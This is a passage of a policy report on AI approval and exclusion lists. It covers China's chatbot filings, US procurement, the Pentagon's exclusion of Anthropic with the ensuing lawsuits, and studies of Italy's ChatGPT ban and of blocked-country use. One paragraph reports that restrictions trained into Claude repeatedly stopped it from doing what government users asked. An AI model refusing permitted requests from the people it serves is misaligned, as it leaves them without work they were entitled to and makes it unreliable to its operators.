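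Companies may have been launching more services, officials may have been working faster, or enforcement may have pushed companies that had ignored the rules to file. The timing offers a weak test of the last explanation. On 30 April, the CAC announced a campaign against AI abuses, including missing filings. With a wait of about two months, companies that applied in response should have reached the list from July onwards. But the monthly average rose only slightly, from 60 in May and June to 64 in July to October, so the totals show no clear sign of a rush of applications.

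The totals show that the system is not a blanket barrier. The regulator accepts two services a day, which lets a competitive industry operate, and companies evidently think a place on the list is worth the trouble.

China's filing records are a bad measure of how many distinct models exist. For *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the consultancy Trivium China compiled all the CAC's records up to April 2025 and found 3,739 entries from about 2,000 companies. Of these, 3,234 were algorithm filings for deep synthesis, and only 505 came from the newer generative AI procedures. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, including a customer service chatbot and a program that generates dance videos, while DeepSeek had three. The product's name or description included "large model" in 971 entries, but Trivium China suspected that most of these were lightly adapted copies of a few well-known models.

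In the same spreadsheet, state-affiliated bodies held about 22 percent of the entries and foreign companies held 0.5 percent, or about 19, including healthcare tools from the British company Haleon and the American company GE. The small foreign share doesn't establish that China has a policy of keeping foreign companies out, because the spreadsheet doesn't distinguish companies that never applied from those that the CAC quietly discouraged. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

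There are also figures on use, but they come from officials promoting their cities. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) credited the city's leading models with 1.439 billion registered users and 746 million calls a day. The user total is larger than China's population, so it must count many people more than once. Neither figure shows how much people use unlisted services.

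### Enforcement

The CAC looks for offenders through campaigns. In the first phase of its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 3,500 products. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, which ended by early July, it dealt with more than 14,000. Officials also removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, acted against about 26,000 accounts, and took down more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. These figures come from the CAC's announcement of 6 July, as summarised in 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by a Chinese law firm.

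The 14,000 total is more than six times the number of filed services and registered applications on the list at the end of October. Many AI products evidently reach the Chinese public without an entry of their own. Not all of them are illegal, since the 14,000 include agents, and a filed chatbot platform may host thousands of agents made by its users. The fourfold rise between the two campaigns is also hard to interpret, because the CAC may have searched harder, but there were also many more AI products to find in 2026.

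The published total also combines filing breaches with content breaches, and the CAC hasn't given separate figures. A company commits a filing breach by operating without a required entry, even if its product is harmless, and a company that has filed properly can still commit a content breach. If 10,000 of the 14,000 products lacked a filing, that would mean the list is widely ignored but vigorously enforced, whereas a figure of 500 would mean the campaign was mostly ordinary content moderation. The second phase moved further towards content, with targets such as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online manipulation.

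The July announcement named five large technology companies, and it is easy to misread why. The title of an entry in a regulatory tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation*, goes on to describe the investigation as "involving" Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax (under its Chinese name, Xiyu) and DeepSeek. This could suggest that the CAC had caught them breaking the rules. In fact it was praising them for carrying out their responsibilities:

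- Huawei had added a check of filings and labels to its app store.
- Alibaba had improved its systems for matching known material and blocking keywords.
- Zhipu had built a model to moderate text and images together.
- MiniMax was detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek had added software to its data collection that flags anomalies.

Only MiniMax's measure directly addresses a danger prominent in debates about frontier models. The announcement also suggests that the CAC prefers to handle big developers through regular contact, which lets it ask for changes long before it needs to punish anyone. The published penalties are therefore a poor guide to its influence over the companies with the most users.

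For everyone else, the formal penalties are mild. Besides the warnings and suspensions in the 2023 rules, a company that refuses to correct a filing breach can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) under the 2022 rules. If a company used false information to get its filing, the regulator can cancel the filing. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company with much revenue. Suspension, or removal from the app stores that check filing numbers, is a greater threat because either one cuts the company off from its customers.

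This threat works best on companies with a brand and many users to lose. The owner of a small website that resells access to someone else's chatbot can close it and open another under a new name. To find such sites, Beijing's local office combines platforms' own checks with routine patrols and automated scanning, and Jiangsu province has opened a special channel for complaints. Neither method would reveal how many sites officials had missed.

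### What the records leave out

The list names services, and a service can change its model without changing its name. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but outsiders can't tell from an entry which version is running or whether officials tested it. In April 2025, DeepSeek had three entries but had released more than three models. The CAC may know much more than it publishes, since it stays in contact with providers after launch. If it doesn't know more, a developer could pass the tests with one model and later serve a far more capable one under the same entry.

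The draft of the 2023 rules could have covered internal use, but after companies and academics commented, the government limited the final version to services for the public. A developer therefore has nothing to file for a model it uses only internally, even if that model is its most powerful. This exemption makes sense for controlling content, because a model that the public can't reach can't spread rumours. It is much harder to defend for other risks, because an employee can misuse a model, or a thief can steal it, before the company releases it.

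Exemptions also affect what companies choose to build. Bit Wise suggested that some would turn to business customers, where the hurdles are lower, or launch abroad while waiting for their filing at home. In either case, their models would be in use without being on the list.

The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so the CAC's list doesn't include services that Chinese companies offer only to users abroad. Publishing a model's weights is also different from offering a service. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and abilities close to those of the best hosted models, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. The CAC can decide whether Moonshot may offer a chatbot based on Kimi K3 to people in China, but not what people abroad do with the weights.

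## Purchasing rules and contracts: which AI governments may buy

A purchasing office decides only what its own government buys, whereas China's regulator decides what companies may offer the public. But the purchasing office can enforce its decisions more directly, because it signs the contracts, pays the bills and often runs the network that staff use. A list of approved systems should therefore work better for government purchasing than almost anywhere else.

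### How a chatbot gets approved for federal staff

A vendor that wants US federal employees to use its chatbot usually needs FedRAMP certification, a contract and each agency's consent. Under FedRAMP's traditional procedure, the vendor documents how it protects data, an independent assessor tests those protections, and a federal official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A service that handles moderately sensitive data must meet 323 requirements, covering areas such as encryption, access rights and logging. A newer procedure, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that a completed assessment is adequate, so vendors don't have to prove the same things to each one.

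The assessor examines the cloud service and largely ignores the model's behaviour. The tests should show whether an outsider could read an agency's prompts, but not whether the model produces false information or could help someone break into a network. The companies that get certified are mostly those that can afford good security and a long review. A small developer can avoid some of the cost by selling its model through a large cloud host that is already certified.

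The General Services Administration's agreements make approved products easy to order and, so far, very cheap. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for one dollar, and Google charged 47 cents. An agency can still buy a different chatbot, but it has to run its own purchase and pay a normal price. The extra work and expense probably steer agencies towards the approved products more than any prohibition does.

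Each agency then decides which tools its staff may use and with what data. These decisions can differ between offices and change quickly. The administrative office of the House of Representatives barred Microsoft's Copilot from House computers in March 2024, fearing that it would leak data to outside cloud services. In September 2025, the House announced that it would give Copilot to staff. For about 18 months, House staff who followed the rules could not use one of the most widely sold AI assistants on their work computers, while staff at some executive agencies could.

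The Pentagon runs its own security reviews and offers staff a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil for unclassified work. Its classified networks have different suppliers and security levels (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A soldier writing a training plan may therefore be able to use a model that an analyst handling classified material in the same building cannot.

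Canada takes a looser approach. Since 2019 its government has kept a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, sorted into three bands by the size of contract they may win. A company qualifies by showing that it has done comparable work and has a sound approach to AI ethics. Departments can then invite bids from listed companies without opening the competition to everyone. They can also buy AI through ordinary procurement, so an unlisted company loses a quick route to government customers but can still compete for other contracts. Because the list names companies rather than models, it doesn't determine which model a department gets, and neither does a FedRAMP certificate.

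### Bans on Chinese systems

American states began by banning DeepSeek's app from state-issued devices. Texas did so on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks with bans that also covered state-run networks. An IT department can easily enforce such a ban on equipment it manages, but a state contractor can use DeepSeek in its own offices unless its contract forbids it.

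Device bans are also a poor fit for models that American firms host. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own cloud services the same week as the Texas ban. Customers who use R1 this way send no data to China, which removes the main worry behind the state bans, but the developer may still have trained the model to censor some subjects or write insecure code.

The federal bans are broader. The civilian order's rule on third-party applications presumably covers products hosted in the United States. The defence law also applies to contractors, but only for their work on Pentagon contracts. Neither ban stops a contractor from using DeepSeek for its commercial customers.

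Excluding DeepSeek is a weak test of whether an exclusion list can remove a system people rely on, because few federal offices seem to have relied on it. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic is a much harder test.

### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

In early March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the US war with Iran. It mainly used Claude to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them. Analysts accessed Claude partly through Maven, a data platform run by the software company Palantir.

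Anthropic insisted that its contract rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that the law already prohibited what Anthropic feared. It also worried about reliability, because restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had then disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted that these events left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when it was needed.

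The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to back down. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's technology. Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). CBS News reported that Anthropic was the first American company to be given this designation.

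OpenAI announced within hours that it would put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but soon added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, after objections, some of them from inside the company. If the Pentagon was willing to accept those limits from OpenAI, the surveillance clause alone doesn't explain why it excluded Anthropic.

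### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* describes the second law's reach as broader.

To use § 4713, the head of an agency must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and forbid other contractors to use it as a subcontractor on the agency's work. The supplier normally gets a chance to respond first, but the agency head can postpone this in an emergency, as Hegseth did. The law defines the risk as the chance that someone will "sabotage, maliciously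 introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. Anthropic had stated its limits on use openly, so the dispute was largely about whether such a limit could count as manipulation.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under § 4713.

| | § 3252 designation | § 4713 designation |
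|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Spring 2026 | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Finding on the government's motive | Punishment for criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position on 20 November | Blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

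The California judge, Rita Lin (2026), wrote in her March order that she was restoring the situation as it was before 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals judges in Washington declined to pause the other designation but promised a quick hearing, because Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" in the meantime. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that the Pentagon then reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it in early June.

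In her final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process. She called the government's record "slim." In a passage quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also wrote that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

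Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit took nearly the opposite view of the same events. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. He read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to grant something, so an honest supplier that controls what its product will do can be a supply-chain risk. He also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI.

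Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive, deliberately subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it can enforce a contractual limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from the technology trade association CCIA, supports her objection, warning that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

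Her warning applies well beyond Anthropic. Companies that sell hosted models usually attach terms of use and train the models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to exclude most of these companies whenever it disliked their limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words supported the opposite reading. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. That record is suggestive, but three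 cases are a small sample.

Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon might not use Claude again. MeriTalk noted that the August ruling leaves the department free to choose a different vendor through lawful means. Anthropic would regain the right to compete for contracts, but the Pentagon could keep awarding them to its rivals.

### What contractors had to stop doing

Hegseth's first announcement would have affected far more than defence work. Read literally, his ban on "any commercial activity" would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between the military and Anthropic, because all three do business with the Pentagon and sell access to Claude through their cloud services. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

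The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set out the narrower version in a 6 March memo. Military commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, starting with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had stopped using Claude on Pentagon work.

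Government lawyers described a still narrower ban in court. According to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI*, a law firm's summary of the case, the Justice Department told Lin that the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for commercial customers or other federal agencies. The department said the designation did not even stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately. A defence programmer who read the memo would have stopped using Claude, even though the court record could be read to mean that the designation allowed it.

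An announcement alone can be enough to make a small company stop using an AI system if it depends on one customer. Within days of Hegseth's announcement, ten defence start-ups, all backed by the investor J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. J2's managing partner said that most of his companies were involved in large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly. The start-ups acted months before any deadline and before a court had considered the designation.

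Larger contractors had a harder job. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August, report what they found through an online form, and remove all of the products by 1 September. But software companies build on each other's products, so a firm may not know that a tool it licenses sends requests to Claude. One person quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) said contractors may also struggle to ensure that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

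The Pentagon therefore depends on what contractors know and choose to admit. A contractor's certificate is decent evidence that the contractor cancelled its own Claude subscriptions, but weaker evidence about whether the software it buys from others uses Claude.

### Seven months to replace one model

The deadline for removing Claude moved twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August. Davies's March memo set the deadline at 2 September, and a nearly identical memo she issued on 2 April moved it to 29 September. The April memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Lin's suspension of that designation, which she had delayed by seven days, was also due to take effect on 2 April. Davies probably reworded the memo to present the removal as an ordinary change of supplier, which Lin's order allowed.

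The order also passed slowly down the chain of command. The Air Force issued its own instructions, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo.

Replacing the model took months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools in use in the Iran war. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said the transition was about 90 percent complete and that Maven had moved "months ago". A government lawyer said the target for finishing was 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, BBC News Mundo's *El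 Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

It's less clear what the Pentagon lost by switching models. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had good reasons to describe the change as a success, since Sankar's company sells Maven to the Pentagon and Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. People outside the government can't easily check how well analysts do classified work with each model.

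Even so, this is strong evidence that an exclusion list can remove a system from official use. Claude had been the only frontier model on classified networks, but after its exclusion it reportedly had no official use. The Pentagon controls those networks, and analysts can't install a different chatbot on them. Several companies also offered good substitutes that were acceptable to the Pentagon.

The list probably caused only part of the change. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model can change from month to month. Without the ban, the Pentagon would probably have added OpenAI, Google and xAI anyway, and Claude would have lost some of its work to them. The ban's effect is the loss of the use Claude would otherwise have kept, which was surely large but less than its total use in February.

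### Exceptions and use at home

Davies alone could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, and the office requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Michael's 90 percent figure doesn't show how many exemptions she granted or whether exemptions covered the remaining 10 percent.

An exception surfaced in April. Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios also reported wider use within the department and suggested that the government's need for cybersecurity was outweighing its feud with Anthropic. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Neither article establishes whether the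 NSA had a formal exemption.

If the report is right, the ban was weakest where Anthropic was hardest to replace. An analyst who needs intelligence reports summarized can use ChatGPT or Gemini. But an agency that wants the best available tool for finding flaws in software may have only one supplier, which makes its own department's ban hard to obey. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use purchasing lists to restrict the most capable models, because those have the fewest substitutes.

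The ban also doesn't cover what officials use at home. At a conference in September, one US official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent about paying for Claude privately and using it at home. The official claimed to get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. Much of the complaint was about missing features. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build AI agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox. The official did not admit to taking government work home, but people who find the approved tool that much slower have an obvious reason to use another one.

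### What public AI inventories can test

US law requires most federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. In principle, an outsider could compare these inventories with the approved lists and look for unapproved tools. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish theirs, so outsiders can't check the Anthropic ban this way.

The civilian inventories also have gaps. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 20 of them in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15. Two years later it reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total AI uses had roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. Those figures show rapid official adoption, though part of the increase may come from more complete counting.

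The inventories count projects, so a chatbot for thousands of employees and a small pilot can each be one entry. An entry may not identify the model behind the product. Above all, officials can list only the tools they know about, so an inventory won't show that an employee pasted a report into a personal ChatGPT account. An agency could publish a careful inventory while its staff ignored the approved list. Network logs and staff surveys would better show which tools staff use, but agencies rarely publish either.

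### Do purchasing lists affect everyone else?

A purchasing list mainly affects government work, including work done by contractors. The J2 start-ups dropped Claude for defence uses, and the Justice Department conceded that contractors could keep it for everything else. A consultant might therefore use ChatGPT on a Pentagon project and Claude on a project for a bank. Some firms will probably drop a banned product entirely to avoid running two systems, but many have little reason to if the product is good and their defence business is small.

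Money does shift between suppliers. OpenAI gained classified work within hours. Small defence AI companies began getting calls from generals and investors, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Those companies may develop products that other customers buy, though a general's interest doesn't guarantee a large contract.

Government buyers have had mixed success in changing AI products. Vendors add the security features that FedRAMP requires partly because banks and hospitals want them too. Changing what a model may do has been harder. The Pentagon, with one of the world's largest budgets, threatened to exclude Anthropic, but the company still wouldn't remove its two limits. OpenAI was more accommodating, but its staff helped push it back towards a limit on surveillance.

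Governments can also write purchasing rules that affect what contractors use in their other work. A 2018 US law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use Huawei equipment as a substantial part of their own systems, even for work unrelated to the government, so any company that wants federal business has a reason to remove the equipment everywhere. Hegseth's original announcement would have had a similar, and probably greater, effect on Claude, because it covered the cloud hosts that sell the model to everyone else. The Pentagon dropped that version within weeks, and Claude stayed on sale to the rest of the economy.

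## Natural experiments and audits: what happens when access is blocked

The Pentagon could remove Claude from official use because it runs the networks its analysts work on. A government that bars a chatbot nationwide doesn't control most people's computers, and neither does a developer that refuses to serve certain countries. Both usually rely on the developer's servers to turn away anyone who seems to be in a blocked country. The main studies of how users respond to these blocks use data from 2023 and early 2024, when ChatGPT had few rivals, so they describe a market that has since changed a lot.

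### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023, a security fault let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat history and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then found that OpenAI had broken Italian and EU privacy law, and on 30 March it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales. The next day it blocked Italian internet addresses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that no press article had warned of the ban. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the regulator's deadline for meeting its conditions, according to Fortune (2023). By then it had added age checks and a way for people to object to their data being used in training.

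As Apple did in China, OpenAI blocked access itself. The ban covered only ChatGPT, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT makes a useful natural experiment because it was sudden and applied to only one country, so researchers can use countries that kept ChatGPT as a comparison. If output fell by 5 percent in Italy and 2 percent in France, for example, they would attribute about 3 percentage points of Italy's fall to the ban.

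While the ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a study of over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They mainly looked at releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days of the ban. The average was 2.4 percent, so releases fell by about half. They recovered over the following business days.

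That result is weaker than it sounds. The main table contains 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering releases and three other measures of activity, users with and without an organisation, and two periods. Only the fall in releases was statistically significant. If the ban had done nothing and the 16 estimates were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be more than half.

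A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They used data on over 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. This time they mainly measured whether a user did any productive work on the site each day. The ban had no significant overall effect on output in its first four working days, although Italian users resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects.

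Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two business days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing these users down by giving them code with errors they couldn't spot, though they accept that it may simply have distracted them. The rise in activity isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level once they correct for the number of comparisons. Project owners also accepted more of the changes that less experienced users proposed, and that increase remains significant after the correction.

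Both papers cover only the first days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers all four weeks, plus the eight weeks before and four weeks after, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Italian users' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Output from the quarter of users who had joined most recently fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users' output didn't change significantly.

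| | Compared with | Part of the ban studied | Output overall | Output of less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 3–11 April | Releases halved for two business days among users with an organisation; no other significant change | No significant change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 3–6 April | No significant change | About 10% more likely to be active for two business days |
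| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

The 2024 and 2025 papers differ even on whether the ban helped or harmed less experienced programmers. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to see the effect on software projects. But they got similar results when they repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, so the length of the study can't be the whole explanation. The papers also use different comparison countries and define inexperience differently. Bonabi and colleagues measured output by counting each user's contributions, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether there were any. A user who made one contribution a day instead of ten would look less productive by the first measure but not by the second.

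### From output to use

None of these papers observed anyone using ChatGPT. If programmers' output didn't change, they may have kept using ChatGPT despite the ban, switched to Copilot, or worked just as well without either. A four-week fall in output is more informative, because it would be hard to explain if nearly everyone had regained access within days.

To check for a switch to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and 8.5 percent in the others. A partial switch to Copilot would produce that pattern, but the gap is well within the margin of error, and they found no evidence of substantial switching. They also ruled out a move to other chatbots because Google, Meta and Anthropic had not yet made theirs available in Italy. Their list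 leaves out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which already ran on an OpenAI model.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the ban. On the ban's first working day, Google searches about bypass tools were 52 points higher, on an index from 0 to 100, than the level they estimated for Italy without a ban. The increase faded over the next three days, but people may have stopped searching because they had found something that worked or because they had lost interest. Use of one such tool was about 9 percent higher over the week. The data also don't show how many searchers were ChatGPT users. Some Italians clearly tried to get round the ban, but these figures can't be used to calculate what share of users kept using ChatGPT.

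Data on financial analysts provide more direct evidence that use fell. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured AI-generated text in analysts' reports and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. This is a good comparison because both groups were reacting to the same company news. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing, as one would expect if the ban was the cause.

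The size of the fall in the number of forecasts is harder to believe. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of the 2023 working paper, reports a 29 percent drop. ChatGPT was four months old, and many analysts presumably weren't using it. If half of them were, and the others' output didn't change, the users would have had to cut their forecasts by 58 percent. Something else may have reduced Italian analysts' output that month, or the estimate may be imprecise.

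Analysts and programmers may have responded differently because of where they work. Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) point out that many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms, which place few limits on their computers. Large companies often forbid bypass tools on their networks. An analyst at a bank therefore faced two control points, OpenAI's servers and the employer's network, while a freelance programmer faced only OpenAI's servers.

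The 2023 paper found that the share prices of Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI fell by around 9 percent during the ban, relative to those of less exposed companies. However, the losses did not reverse in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Investors may have been more worried about future European regulation than about the four-week ban itself, so the prices are poor evidence of how much use the ban prevented.

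### Scientists in countries that OpenAI doesn't serve

OpenAI lists the countries where people may use its products, which is an allowlist of places instead of systems. China, Russia and Iran are not on the list. China also restricts foreign chatbots, so a scientist in Beijing trying to use ChatGPT in 2023 faced barriers from both OpenAI and China.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for ChatGPT's style in scientific writing to test whether those barriers worked. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish each one. They then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions by their wording. It averages the probabilities from four standard methods and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the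 average is above 50 percent.

Bao and colleagues ran the classifier on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them. The data covered about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine from BioRxiv and MedRxiv, and about 106,000 from arXiv, mostly in fields such as computer science, mathematics and physics. They counted a preprint as coming from a country without access only if none of its authors worked somewhere that OpenAI served, so a preprint by a scientist in China and a co-author in California didn't count.

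The newest version of the study appeared in a journal in 2025. *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Price 2025) reproduces its abstract, which estimates that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of preprints by August 2023. The abstract puts use 7.7 percent higher in restricted countries, which appears to mean percentage points. In the 2024 version, the classifier flagged 22.3 percent of August 2023 preprints from China and 11.1 percent of those from countries with access.

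Some of those are false alarms. The classifier also flagged a few preprints from before ChatGPT's launch, when hardly anyone could have used such a tool:

| | Countries without access | Countries with access |
|---|---|---|
| BioRxiv and MedRxiv | 2.35% | 2.01% |
| arXiv | 2.77% | 4.45% |

Errors this small can't explain the gap between China and the rest. On arXiv they make the gap look smaller than it is, because the classifier wrongly flagged more preprints from countries with access. After subtracting the false positives, roughly a fifth of Chinese preprints that month still show signs of ChatGPT, so the block wasn't keeping determined researchers from using it.

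It is much harder to tell whether the block reduced use. OpenAI has excluded China since ChatGPT's launch, so researchers can't compare Chinese use before and after the block, as they can for Italy. They can only compare China with other countries, where scientists may have wanted ChatGPT less. Suppose that without restrictions, Chinese scientists would have used it in 40 percent of their abstracts. The restrictions would then have cut use almost by half, even though the actual rate of 22 percent is double the rate elsewhere.

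Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, since scientists there have similar reasons to want help with their writing. ChatGPT use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. This makes a large hidden effect less likely but doesn't rule one out. More than 80 percent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours. If Chinese scientists face more pressure to publish in English than Japanese or South Korean scientists, they could want ChatGPT more regardless of the block.

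The timing also complicates the result. In ChatGPT's first ten weeks, before Google announced a rival, the study found no significant difference between countries with and without access. Over the full period to March 2024, use in biology and medicine was 7.9 points higher in countries without access, and use on arXiv was 2.2 points higher. But Baidu opened a chatbot to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023, so some of the later writing may have come from a legal Chinese system with a similar style. The gap had opened before then, when ChatGPT was still by far the most likely source.

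The classifier also covers only abstracts. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists in countries with access might use ChatGPT more for other tasks, such as programming, in which case the study would understate their total use. The study is good evidence that a lot of use continued in China despite the block, but much weaker evidence that the block had no effect.

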